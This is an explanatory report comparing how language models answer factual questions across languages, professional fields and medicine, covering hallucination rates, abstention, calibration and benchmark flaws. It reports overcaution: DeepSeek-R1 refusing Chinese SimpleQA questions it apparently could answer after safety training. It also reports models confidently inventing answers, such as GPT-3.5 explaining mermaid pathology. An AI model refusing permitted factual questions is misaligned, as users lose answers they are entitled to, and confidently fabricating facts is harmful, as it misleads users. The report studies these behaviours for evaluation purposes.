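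MultiLoKo also shows that a model's score in a language can depend on whether the questions were written locally or translated from English. The largest difference in any one language was 22 points for GPT-4o, 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. The local questions were harder in some languages and easier in others, so for these models the average difference across languages was less than one point. Models ranked in the same order on both sets. A translated English test would therefore have been adequate for choosing the best model on average, but misleading about which languages each model handles badly.

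Translation quality also affects scores. When Google Translate replaced human translators, every model's average fell, GPT-4o's by 4.5 points. That is more than GPT-4o lost when local questions were in English, so a reader of a paired test with poor translations could easily mistake a translation problem for a language barrier.

### English and search on MSQA

Chen and colleagues compared MSQA's original questions about local culture with English translations, with and without retrieval.

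| Score | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Question translated into English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

The paper doesn't name the model or models behind these scores or define the score. The starting score of 21.1 is lower than the percentage correct for any of the 21 models in its main results, so the scores probably come from a weak model or a harder selection of questions. A weak model would also fit with English helping here, since English hurt the best models on MultiLoKo. On KoLasSimpleQA, most models did better in the original language on language-specific questions, while on KoSimpleQA the effect of language depended on the model.

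Translation raised the score by 4.4 points. If the score is the percentage of correct answers, that gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had got wrong. This is a net figure, so translation may have corrected more answers than that and made others wrong, for instance by misspelling a name. We can't tell from the four totals alone how many answers changed in each direction.

Search raised the score by 4.8 points when the question was in the original language but by only 0.3 points when it was in English. One reason may be that little evidence was available in English. Chen and colleagues looked for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for 43, or 4.7%, so a model probably couldn't answer most of MSQA from ordinary English web pages. But the check covered only evidence that was easy to find, and a model's training text may include books and other material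 that the check missed.

Every question came with a source, so the small gains from search do not show that the remaining facts are undocumented. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index many local sources poorly and that models sometimes fail to use what a search returns. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained four to five points from search, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 39.0% right in the main results, so this comparison must have used different questions or scoring. Retrieval helped far more on Chinese SimpleQA, raising GPT-4o's F-score by 22 points, but that benchmark had excluded questions whose answers the search results contradicted. Supplying the source passage itself, as in ECLeKTic, would better test whether the models could use the evidence.

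### How many failures come from missing knowledge?

When models get local questions wrong in the local language, switching to English corrects roughly 13% to 16% of the errors for the best models on MultiLoKo and a net 6% in the MSQA experiment. So only a minority of these failures involve facts the model can reach in English but not in the local language. The language barrier matters more when people ask about other places. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro lost about a third of its correct answers when the language changed, although some of that loss was random variation.

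The other errors don't all come from missing knowledge. English is only one alternative language, and a model that fails on a Malay question in both Malay and English might succeed in Indonesian. A model can also store a fact but be unable to recall it in any language. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts it tested, yet fail to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. The paper attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. Recall fails more often for less popular facts and for questions that ask about a fact in the less usual direction.

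The less popular facts are the most similar to those in MSQA and MultiLoKo, but a local custom with one source in Malay is probably less likely to be stored at all. Repeated attempts on MSQA give some evidence that models know facts they miss in a single answer. Chen and colleagues asked each question up to 32 times and counted it as correct if any answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored substantially higher this way than with one attempt, without any change of language. Some of the extra right answers were surely lucky guesses, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the facts the model had learned.

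## Do models admit ignorance equally often in every language?

A model that lacks a fact or can't retrieve it can decline to answer instead of giving a false answer. On the Korean test, Llama 3.1-70B and HCX SEED-14B declined far less often in Korean than in English.

### The same models in English and Chinese

Five models appear in both the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues and the Chinese SimpleQA results of He and colleagues. The hallucination rates below are calculated from the published grades.

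| Model (%) | Correct: English | Correct: Chinese | Not attempted: English | Not attempted: Chinese | Hallucination rate: English | Hallucination rate: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 37.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 59.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 98 | 97 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 84 | 66 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 39.5 | 28.5 | 20.6 | 69 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 46.2 | 35.0 | 27.4 | 51 | 49 |

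The models' tendency to decline changed much less between the tests than their accuracy did. The share of correct answers was 17 to 31 points higher on the easier Chinese test, but four of the five hallucination rates changed by three points or less. The models also ranked in the same order, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most inclined to decline and GPT-4o mini the least.

o1-preview is the exception. It declined about 16% of the English questions it did not answer correctly and 34% of the Chinese ones. Neither paper explains the difference, which may have nothing to do with language, since the two tests have different questions and judges.

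For these models, the English hallucination rate helps predict the share of Chinese questions answered wrongly, if the Chinese accuracy is already known. GPT-4o did not correctly answer 40.7% of the Chinese questions. Multiplying this by its English hallucination rate predicts that it would answer 40.0% of the Chinese questions wrongly, and it actually answered 39.3% wrongly. The same method is within two points for GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and Claude, and about six points too high for o1-preview. Using the English *incorrect* rate as the prediction would have been off by 10 to 29 points.

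All five models date from 2024, so this is history. (He and colleagues also don't say which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they used, and Anthropic released two under that name.)

Llama 3.1-70B behaved differently in Chinese too. On Chinese SimpleQA, it declined 9.4% of the questions. Its hallucination rate was 85%, compared with 25% when Ko and colleagues ran it on the English SimpleQA. Different teams ran the two tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction matches the Korean results. Perhaps Meta used mostly English examples to train the model to decline, and the behavior didn't transfer to other languages.

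### Nine languages on one test

KoLasSimpleQA allows a wider comparison because Jiang and colleagues used one prompt and one judge for all nine languages. They asked models for their "best guess", which discourages declining, so the abstention rates are probably lower than in ordinary use. The next table gives hallucination rates, again calculated from the grades, on the language-specific questions, which come from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia.

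| Hallucination rate (%) | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 39 | 69 | 82 | 96 | 93 |
| Korean | 40 | 61 | 67 | 97 | 97 |
| Russian | 42 | 69 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Hungarian | 44 | 72 | 73 | 95 | 98 |
| Arabic | 47 | 76 | 79 | 98 | 98 |
| Czech | 51 | 67 | 85 | 98 | 98 |
| Serbian | 53 | 75 | 87 | 91 | 98 |
| Thai | 58 | 73 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
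| Vietnamese | 75 | 82 | 84 | 95 | 100 |

In every language, o1-mini has the lowest rate, followed by GPT-4o and then Qwen2.5-72B, with Llama and DeepSeek-R1 above them. The rates themselves are less consistent across languages than this order. GPT-4o's range from 61% to 82%, but much of that spread could be chance, because each language has only 57 to 127 of these questions.

Chance can't explain the gap between o1-mini's 75% in Vietnamese, where it declined 21% of the questions, and its 57% in Chinese. Vietnamese was also among the easier languages on this part of the test. One of the Vietnamese questions asks which city a certain commune belongs to, and a model can make a plausible guess without having read about the commune. If many Vietnamese questions are like that, models may have guessed more often because of the questions, not the language.

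GPT-4o's behaviour depended more on the type of question than on the language. In Chinese, it declined none of the general questions, which concern world-famous subjects, and 24% of the language-specific ones. Across the nine languages, it declined about 1% of the general questions and 20% of the language-specific ones. Part of the gap arises because it answered most of the general questions correctly. But its hallucination rate was also higher on the general questions, at 93% compared with 71%. A model that is wrong about a famous subject has usually been trained on a lot of text about it and can produce a plausible answer. It may more easily detect that it lacks an answer when the name in the question is entirely unfamiliar.

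How often a model declines to answer can change even more between versions. The preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B declined 56% of the language-specific questions, and the finished version declined 5%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by about 6 percentage points, and the share answered wrongly rose by about 45.

This comparison leaves out English because the test has no native English questions, and Jiang and colleagues report F-scores and calibration for the English translations but not abstention rates. So their results can't show whether other models share Llama's tendency to decline mostly in English.

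### Claude Opus 4.7 in Chinese, Thai and Russian

Most recent models hardly ever decline to answer, whatever the language. Of the 15 highest-ranked models on MSQA, only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined more than 7% of the questions. The other 13 had hallucination rates of about 89% or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2.6% of the MSQA questions, close to the 2% that Epoch AI measured for the model in English before Epoch AI began telling models to guess. When models decline this rarely, their rates can't differ much between languages.

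Chen and colleagues do not publish abstention rates by language, but their other figures limit what those rates could have been. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 38.8% of questions overall, probably mostly in Russian, Thai and Chinese, where its F-scores were 30.8, 16.9 and 11.3, against 58.4 in English.

If *a* is the share of questions a model attempts, the F-score formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a)

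An F-score of 11.3 could mean either that Claude answered every Chinese question and got 11.3% right, or that it declined 94% of them and answered the other 6% correctly.

The overall results show that Claude did not attempt every question in all three weak languages, Chinese, Thai and Russian. It answered 21.7% of all 1,064 questions wrongly, or about 231. If it had attempted every question in those three languages, its F-scores there would equal its percentages correct, and it would have given about 276 wrong answers in those languages alone.

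Working through all the combinations that fit both the overall rates and the F-score in each language gives tighter limits. Claude must have declined at least 60% or so of the questions in Chinese, Thai and Russian taken together, and at most about 30% in the other eight languages. In Chinese alone, it declined at least 55% or so, which is more often than it can have declined in English, and it got no more than about 8% right. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, must have got at least 28% of the same Chinese questions right to reach its F-score of 43.9. So abstention accounts for a large part of the fall, and Opus 4.7 probably declined many questions that it could have answered. (These limits assume that the F-scores and the overall rates come from the same runs.)

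It is unclear why this happened. Unfamiliar scripts are an unlikely reason, because Opus 4.7 scored 62.8 in Korean, higher than Opus 4.6. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first marked each response right or wrong. A second reading then sorted the wrong ones into incorrect answers and abstentions, which include refusals, expressions of uncertainty and incomplete responses. This grading therefore can't distinguish caution from a technical fault that cut off Claude's responses in some languages.

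It is also uncertain how accurately the second reading sorted them. Chen and colleagues had people check 600 of the judge's grades, and the checkers agreed with 98%. But they checked only whether a response contained the right answer, and the sample included no responses from Opus 4.7 and none in Chinese.

### When "not attempted" does not mean "I don't know"

SimpleQA grades a response as "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. A model can therefore get this grade without recognising any gap in its knowledge.

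Models sometimes refuse questions on policy grounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the reasoning model of that name, reports that the model answered 63.7% of the Chinese SimpleQA questions correctly, against 68.0% for DeepSeek's earlier V3. It attributes the lower score mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety training, and says R1 would have scored over 70% without that training. R1 apparently knew the answers to many of the questions it refused.

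Such a refusal depends on the topic of a question, not on whether the model would answer it correctly, but it can still make the model seem better at declining questions it would get wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Its developer then trains it to refuse a sensitive topic that covers 10 of the questions, 7 of which it used to get right. It now gives 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate has fallen to 73%, although it is no better at distinguishing the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

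The distortion can also differ by language, because a topic that is sensitive in one country may come up more often in questions written there, and it depends on the particular questions. On the Chinese part of KoLasSimpleQA, R1 declined none of the general questions and 3% of the language-specific ones. It declined less often than V3 and beat it on both sets. Either those questions don't cover the topics R1 refuses, or the version Jiang and colleagues used through Alibaba's cloud service behaved differently.

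Technical failures are another source of false abstentions. QwQ-Plus, a commercial reasoning model from Alibaba, declined 45% of the language-specific questions on KoLasSimpleQA and 42% of the much easier general questions. The open QwQ-32B declined fewer than 1% of the general questions. Ignorance can't explain why a capable model failed to answer so many easy questions. Its responses may have been cut off before they reached an answer, because Jiang and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) per response.

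An evaluator can separate these cases from admissions of ignorance by reading a sample of the abstentions in each language, or by repeating the questions with an instruction to guess. A model that declined because it was unsure will usually answer the second time, while one following a policy will probably refuse again. Comparing abstention on easy and hard questions, as with QwQ-Plus, takes less work and needs no further runs.

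### Confidence in different languages

A model that never declines could still be useful if it attached a low confidence to its doubtful answers, because the user could then ignore those. The usual measure of how well confidence matches accuracy is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, typically ten groups of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

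ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and 20 with 55% confidence, and half the answers in each group are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 45 and 5 points. The weighted average is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 37 points. Zero is a perfect score, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. A model that is right 40% of the time and gives a confidence of 40% for every answer has an error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which answers to trust.

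Jiang and colleagues measured this error for twelve models, with questions in the original languages and in English translation.

| Calibration error (points) | General: original language | General: English | Language-specific: original language | Language-specific: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 13 | 6 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 43 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 | 33 | 34 |
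| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7 | 4 | 57 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30 | 11 | 63 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 15 | 71 | 67 |

They conclude that models are best calibrated in English. On the general questions, every model had a lower calibration error in English, and the difference was largest for small models. But most models also answered these questions more accurately in English, and a model that always expresses high confidence will have a lower calibration error when it is right more often.

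On the language-specific questions, the advantage of English comes almost entirely from the two Llama models. The other ten average 48 points in both cases. Ko and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama 3.1-70B on Korean questions. So Llama declines more readily and is better calibrated in English. For most of the other models, the language of a question about local facts made little difference to calibration.

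The subject of the question mattered much more, with an average calibration error of 13 points on the general questions and 50 on the language-specific ones. When a model is overconfident in every group, this error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The twelve models got about 73% of the general questions right and 18% of the language-specific ones, which implies average confidence of roughly 86% and 68%. Their confidence was therefore about 18 points lower on the language-specific questions, while their accuracy was 55 points lower.

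Better-calibrated models don't always decline more questions. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 answered similar shares of the language-specific questions correctly, 29% and 27% on average. R1's calibration error was 18 points lower, yet it declined only 2% of the questions, while V3 declined 6%. When R1's confidence was low, it reported this in its confidence figure but still gave an answer, as the prompt had instructed. A developer could use such figures to withhold answers below some level of confidence, but would have to find the right level separately for local facts.

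For Chinese SimpleQA, He and colleagues published calibration curves but no error figures. As Wei and colleagues had found in English, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also better calibrated than smaller ones. Every model was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%. Comparing the Chinese and English curves can't show whether any model was better calibrated in one language, because the two tests differ so much in difficulty.

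The models tested on MSQA are newer but poorly calibrated. Chen and colleagues report calibration errors of 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Each figure combines all eleven languages, so they don't show whether confidence is less reliable in Thai than in English. Gemini's figure is also hard to reconcile with its 67.9% accuracy in the main results, because a model that accurate could be overconfident by at most 32.1 points, even if it gave every answer 100% confidence. Gemini must either have been underconfident about some answers or have been less accurate in the calibration experiment.

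In this experiment, the models were prompted to allow for gaps in their knowledge of other cultures and not to overstate what they knew. Most models were still right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated a confidence above 90%.

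## How do error rates differ between fields of expertise?

To compare fields, a test must vary the subject while keeping the language fixed. AA-Omniscience does this with 6,000 English questions in six fields: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, released it in November 2025. They chose fields where people increasingly use language models and which together account for 44% of US wages. Dedicated tests of medicine and law cover those fields in more depth, but AA-Omniscience uses the same prompt and judge for all six.

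### How a model writes the questions

OpenAI's GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, and people only review the results. It starts from recent, authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turns facts in them into questions with a short, exact answer. Only an expert should know the answers, and Jackson and colleagues check this by trying each question on models from several developers. They also remove questions that are too similar to one another.

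GPT-5 rewrites ambiguous questions or drops them. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Questions must also test knowledge of the subject rather than of a particular document. This rule removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Law is an exception because lawyers need to know section numbers.

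A fact from a professional source can still be trivia, although Jackson and colleagues contrast their questions with "trivia style" knowledge. One sample question in the judge's instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County). A good Arkansas lawyer might well not know this, and a model that answers correctly may still be poor at law.

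### The prompt and the four grades

Models answer the questions closed-book. The prompt gives the topic and instructs the model to provide only the answer and to be clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The abstention rates were therefore measured under a prompt that invites models to decline.

The judge grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. When a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and 25 is partly correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. A response that admits ignorance but mentions two possible names counts as not attempted, whereas SimpleQA's judge marks a hedged answer with two names as incorrect.

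A partly correct answer has the same effect on the hallucination rate as an abstention. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partly right and 30 wrong, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. If the judge had marked the five partly correct answers as wrong, the rate would have been 35/60, or 58%.

The rules for near misses depend on the kind of answer, which affects comparisons between fields. A rounded quantity can be partly correct, but section and version numbers must match exactly. For example, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference answer is NumPy version 1.5.0. Law and software presumably have more answers that must match exactly than business or health, so the same imprecision could produce a higher hallucination rate in law and software.

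The instructions also treat quantities inconsistently. They count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. They even accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, though they don't publish the rate of agreement.

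The main score is the net score, which they originally called the Omniscience Index. Partly correct answers count as zero in it, like abstentions.

### Results at release and since

At release, only three of the 36 models had a positive net score: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. The table adds some later results, and "about" marks figures calculated from the other two columns.

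| Model and date | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 48 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 39 | 64 | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16 | 26 | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39 | 81 | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57 | about 86 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67 | about 73 | 43 |
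| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), new questions, November 2026 | 68 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), new questions, November 2026 | about 59 | 11 | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better net score because it often declined to answer. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models generally got more questions right but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. When announcing the test, they noted that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on net score because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

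Net scores rose quickly over the next year. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, according to standings from Jackson and colleagues.

Much of the improvement came from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 had a much higher hallucination rate in September than Claude 4.1 Opus had at release, about 73% against 48%. But it had far fewer questions left to get wrong, so its wrong answers fell from about 31% of all questions to 24%. Someone who looked only at hallucination rates would conclude that Anthropic's best model had become less reliable. (The judge changed twice in between, so small differences mean little.)

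A low hallucination rate can be equally misleading. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, so it is unlikely that it could answer many of the questions correctly, and it must have declined nearly all of them.

Artificial Analysis replaced the questions in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new set of 3,000, which leaves out questions that had become too easy and the 600 the company had published. The new set also adds questions and corrects ones that were ambiguous or had errors. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new one, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points higher, perhaps because the corrections removed mistakes that had counted against strong models.

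Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with a score of 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini answered about nine percentage points fewer questions correctly than Fable, but it gave wrong answers to only about 5%, compared with Fable's 22%. The two would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.54 of a point instead of a full point. Jackson and colleagues have suggested a half-point penalty for a future version, which would put Fable very slightly ahead.

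Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

The test also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests. The index gives the percentage correct a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. With these weights, an extra correct answer can slightly lower a model's total. A model that gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, roughly like Claude Fable 5.1, earns 8.36 points. If it correctly answers one of the declined questions, its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31 and its total falls to 8.35, although its net score rises by a full point.

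### Which models lead in which fields

No model led in every field at release.

| Field | Highest net score, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field. A hospital that chose the best model overall would have missed the best one in health. But the only models to lead any field were the top three overall, so the overall ranking was still good for drawing up a shortlist.

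The ranks of lower-placed models can change more from field to field. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model from xAI, was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues describe only this one such change, and they presumably picked a striking case. They don't say how many points the nine places represent.

Some of the first places may also be due to chance. If the six fields had 1,000 questions each, a net score in one field would have a margin of error of about five points, and the top three models were within five points of one another overall. The researchers ran each model through the questions only once, which they justify with ten repeated runs of some models. The standard deviation of the net score in those runs was below 0.005 (presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it half a point). A second run on the same questions would therefore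 give nearly the same score, but a different set of law questions could still change the order.

The field results can't show whether models make more mistakes in law than in health. The chart colours each field separately, from red for its lowest-scoring model to green for its highest, so a green square in law could stand for a lower score than a green one in health. The underlying scores wouldn't show this either, because nobody has matched question difficulty across fields. MSQA has the same problem with comparisons between languages.

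### Knowledge or caution?

A model may score worse in one field because it can answer fewer questions correctly or because it declines fewer of the questions it can't. The breakdown by field gives only the net score, which combines both effects, so it doesn't show whether hallucination rates vary less across fields than accuracy does.

If *c* is the share of correct answers and *h* the hallucination rate, the net score is

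c − h × (1 − c)

Claude 4.1 Opus had a *c* of 36% and an *h* of 48% across all fields. If it had scored, say, 20 in law and −10 in health, two very different patterns would fit those scores.

| Hypothetical explanation (%) | Correct: law | Correct: health | Hallucination rate: law | Hallucination rate: health | Wrong answers: law | Wrong answers: health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowledge differs | 46 | 26 | 48 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
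| Only caution differs | 36 | 36 | 25 | 72 | 16 | 46 |

If the model had similar hallucination rates in health and law, the overall rate would be a good estimate for both, and a user would only need to know how accurate the model is in each field. If it knew as much about health as about law but made up answers about health far more often, the overall rate would be badly wrong for both.

Anyone can roughly estimate error rates by field by running a model on the 600 published questions from the original test and counting the grades in each field. But each field has only 100 questions, and for a model as accurate as Claude 4.1 Opus, the hallucination rate would be based on about 64 of them. The margin of error would be about 12 points, which is small enough to distinguish the two rows of the table but too large to detect a modest difference. Jackson and colleagues warn against using the public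 questions for results by field.

### Who checks the questions?

GPT-5 writes and filters the questions, so their wording may suit OpenAI's models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and propose using several models in future. GPT-5 did not rank near the top on net score, but it tied with Grok 4 for the highest percentage correct, the measure that familiar wording would help most.

The test is also only in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. This limits the results most in law, since a model that answers questions about Arkansas cases correctly may be unable to answer questions about Korean ones. Facts in physics or anatomy are the same everywhere, although a model may still make more errors when asked about them in another language.

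Artificial Analysis writes the questions, chooses the judge, runs the models and publishes the ranking. It has corrected some of its own errors but doesn't say how many of the original 6,000 questions were faulty. No outside group appears to have published an audit of them, as Google did for SimpleQA.

Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the new public questions were on average only 0.2 points lower than on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. It made this comparison when the new set launched, before developers could have trained on it, so the result shows that the public questions are representative. If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that will be a sign that their training included the public questions.

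Other researchers have started to use the test, but using it does not verify it. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 38 tasks in a study of whether models can tell when they have failed. Twelve models rated their own answers from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Ratings of ability and confidence predicted errors best on tasks that depend on recall, while effort was more useful on reasoning tasks. These findings might help developers decide when a model should decline to answer, but the study groups its tasks by type, not by professional field.

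*HalluHard* (2026), a second test that spans several fields, did have people with knowledge of each field review its questions. It has 250 opening questions each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on coding, and all of them were reviewed. For 50 legal questions that a language model wrote, the reviewer was a law student. However, *HalluHard* tests multi-turn conversations instead of short answers, so its error rates can't be used to check those of AA-Omniscience.

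## What do tests of medical facts show?

A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often the model answers medical questions wrongly and how often it declines to answer. AA-Omniscience includes health questions, but its published results by field combine these two rates into a net score. There are many medical tests, but none appears to match SimpleQA in using short written answers and grading declined questions separately. There also seems to be no published study that tests the same models on comparable general and medical questions, which is the only direct way to find out whether the rates on general questions hold for medical ones.

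### What examination questions hide

Most medical tests for language models use multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. MedQA, for example, draws on the US licensing exam, and MedMCQA draws on Indian entrance exams for postgraduate training. A model has to pick an option, so its abstention rate is zero and, unless it gets every question right, its hallucination rate is 100% by definition.

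Guessing also raises the score. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers to four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that scores 70% may therefore know only 60% of the answers. Models can often rule out an option or two, so they guess better than chance.

In *ReGraM*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used seven sets of medical questions in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. Their baseline system, built on Llama 3.1-8B, averaged 46.2% with options and 31.5% without. Without options, its score fell from 38.8% to 10.2% on one set but rose from 62.8% to 65.7% on another. The grading may explain some of this, because a written answer counted as correct if GPT-4o rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.8 or higher. The grading had no separate category for declining to answer. These are not closed-book results, because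 the system could look up facts in a medical database.

Some exam questions are faulty too. A physician reviewing samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found that a MedMCQA question about the blade angle for a dental procedure had only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its four options. Medical students checking questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) removed one whose answer key gave the ninth cranial nerve as the nerve for chewing. The right answer is the fifth, so a model that knew this would have lost a point.

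### Questions about mermaids

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023), an early test of medical hallucination, used exam questions from India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States in two ways. In the None of the Above test, "none of the above" replaced the correct option. In the False Confidence test, the model had to judge a randomly chosen answer presented in the prompt as a student's.

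For a third test, experts and GPT-3.5 wrote nonsensical questions whose correct answer was "I do not know". One question was which tissue finding would confirm Barrett's oesophagus, a disease of the gullet, in a mermaid. GPT-3.5 chose the finding that would confirm it in a human and explained at length why this would also apply to mermaids.

| Correct (%) | Invented questions | None of the Above | False Confidence |
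|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 99.9 | 58.7 | 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 77.5 | 42.2 |
| Text-Davinci | 82.7 | 63.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.6 | 27.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.5 | 15.0 | 13.3 |

The paper's main text gives 18,866 questions for each test, but its appendix lists only 1,858 invented ones. The published scores support the smaller number. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs a quarter of a point, and Falcon's score of 18.56 matches its accuracy if it answered 1,858 questions and the score is in hundreds of points. (By the same arithmetic, Llama 2 70B's None of the Above score would require it to get every question right, so either that score or the 77.5% must be a mistake.)

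Pal and colleagues conclude that Falcon can distinguish real questions from fake ones. The test doesn't show this, because "I do not know" is the right answer to every invented question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. The wording can also reveal that a question is fake. The mermaid question, for example, opens with "In the realm of improbability", which an examiner would be unlikely to write. A model that rejects this question may still make up an answer to a sensible one about a rare drug.

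Four other Med-HALT tests are closer in form to SimpleQA. They ask the model to recall details of 4,916 medical research articles, such as the title of the article with a given identification number, and the prompts allow it to reply "Unknown". But the results include only the percentage correct, and four models scored exactly 40.46% on at least one of these tests, probably because some default reply counted as correct for that share of the articles. All of these models are long obsolete, so Med-HALT is now mainly useful as a design to learn from.

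### Recognising a false answer

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, test whether a model can detect false medical answers. One of their examples asks how aspirin mainly reduces inflammation, and the false answer says that it blocks calcium channels in immune cells. (In fact it blocks enzymes that help make prostaglandins, substances that promote inflammation.)

A model that sees this answer only has to accept or reject it. It might reject it because calcium channels seem out of place, without being able to state what aspirin does, and a blind guess would be right about half the time. When a user asks the question without supplying an answer, the same model has to give a mechanism and may give a different wrong one. A model that would have answered correctly without seeing a false answer may also accept one that is well written. A detection score therefore can't be used as a hallucination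 rate.

The test has 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset based on medical research articles. Qwen2.5-14B wrote a false answer to each question, and three other models tried to distinguish it from the true answer. The team generally kept false answers that fooled at least one of the three models and classed those that fooled all three as hard. People did little checking.

Pandit and colleagues report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that were false and the share of false answers that were flagged. GPT-4o scored highest overall, with 73.7%, and scored 62.5% on the hard answers. Nine smaller general models averaged 53.3%, and four models with extra medical training averaged 52.2%.

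These scores are worse than they look. If half of the answers were false, a program that flagged every answer as false would score 66.7%, higher than every model except GPT-4o. The paper doesn't give this baseline, but only about half of the answers flagged by the weakest models were false, which suggests that about half of all the answers were.

MedHallu also has a broader definition of a false answer than SimpleQA. About 76% of its false answers are classed as misunderstanding the question. The example for this category asks whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer says that vitamin C is a water-soluble vitamin with a role in immune function. That is true but doesn't answer the question. If many others are similar, MedHallu largely measures whether a model notices that an answer doesn't address the question.

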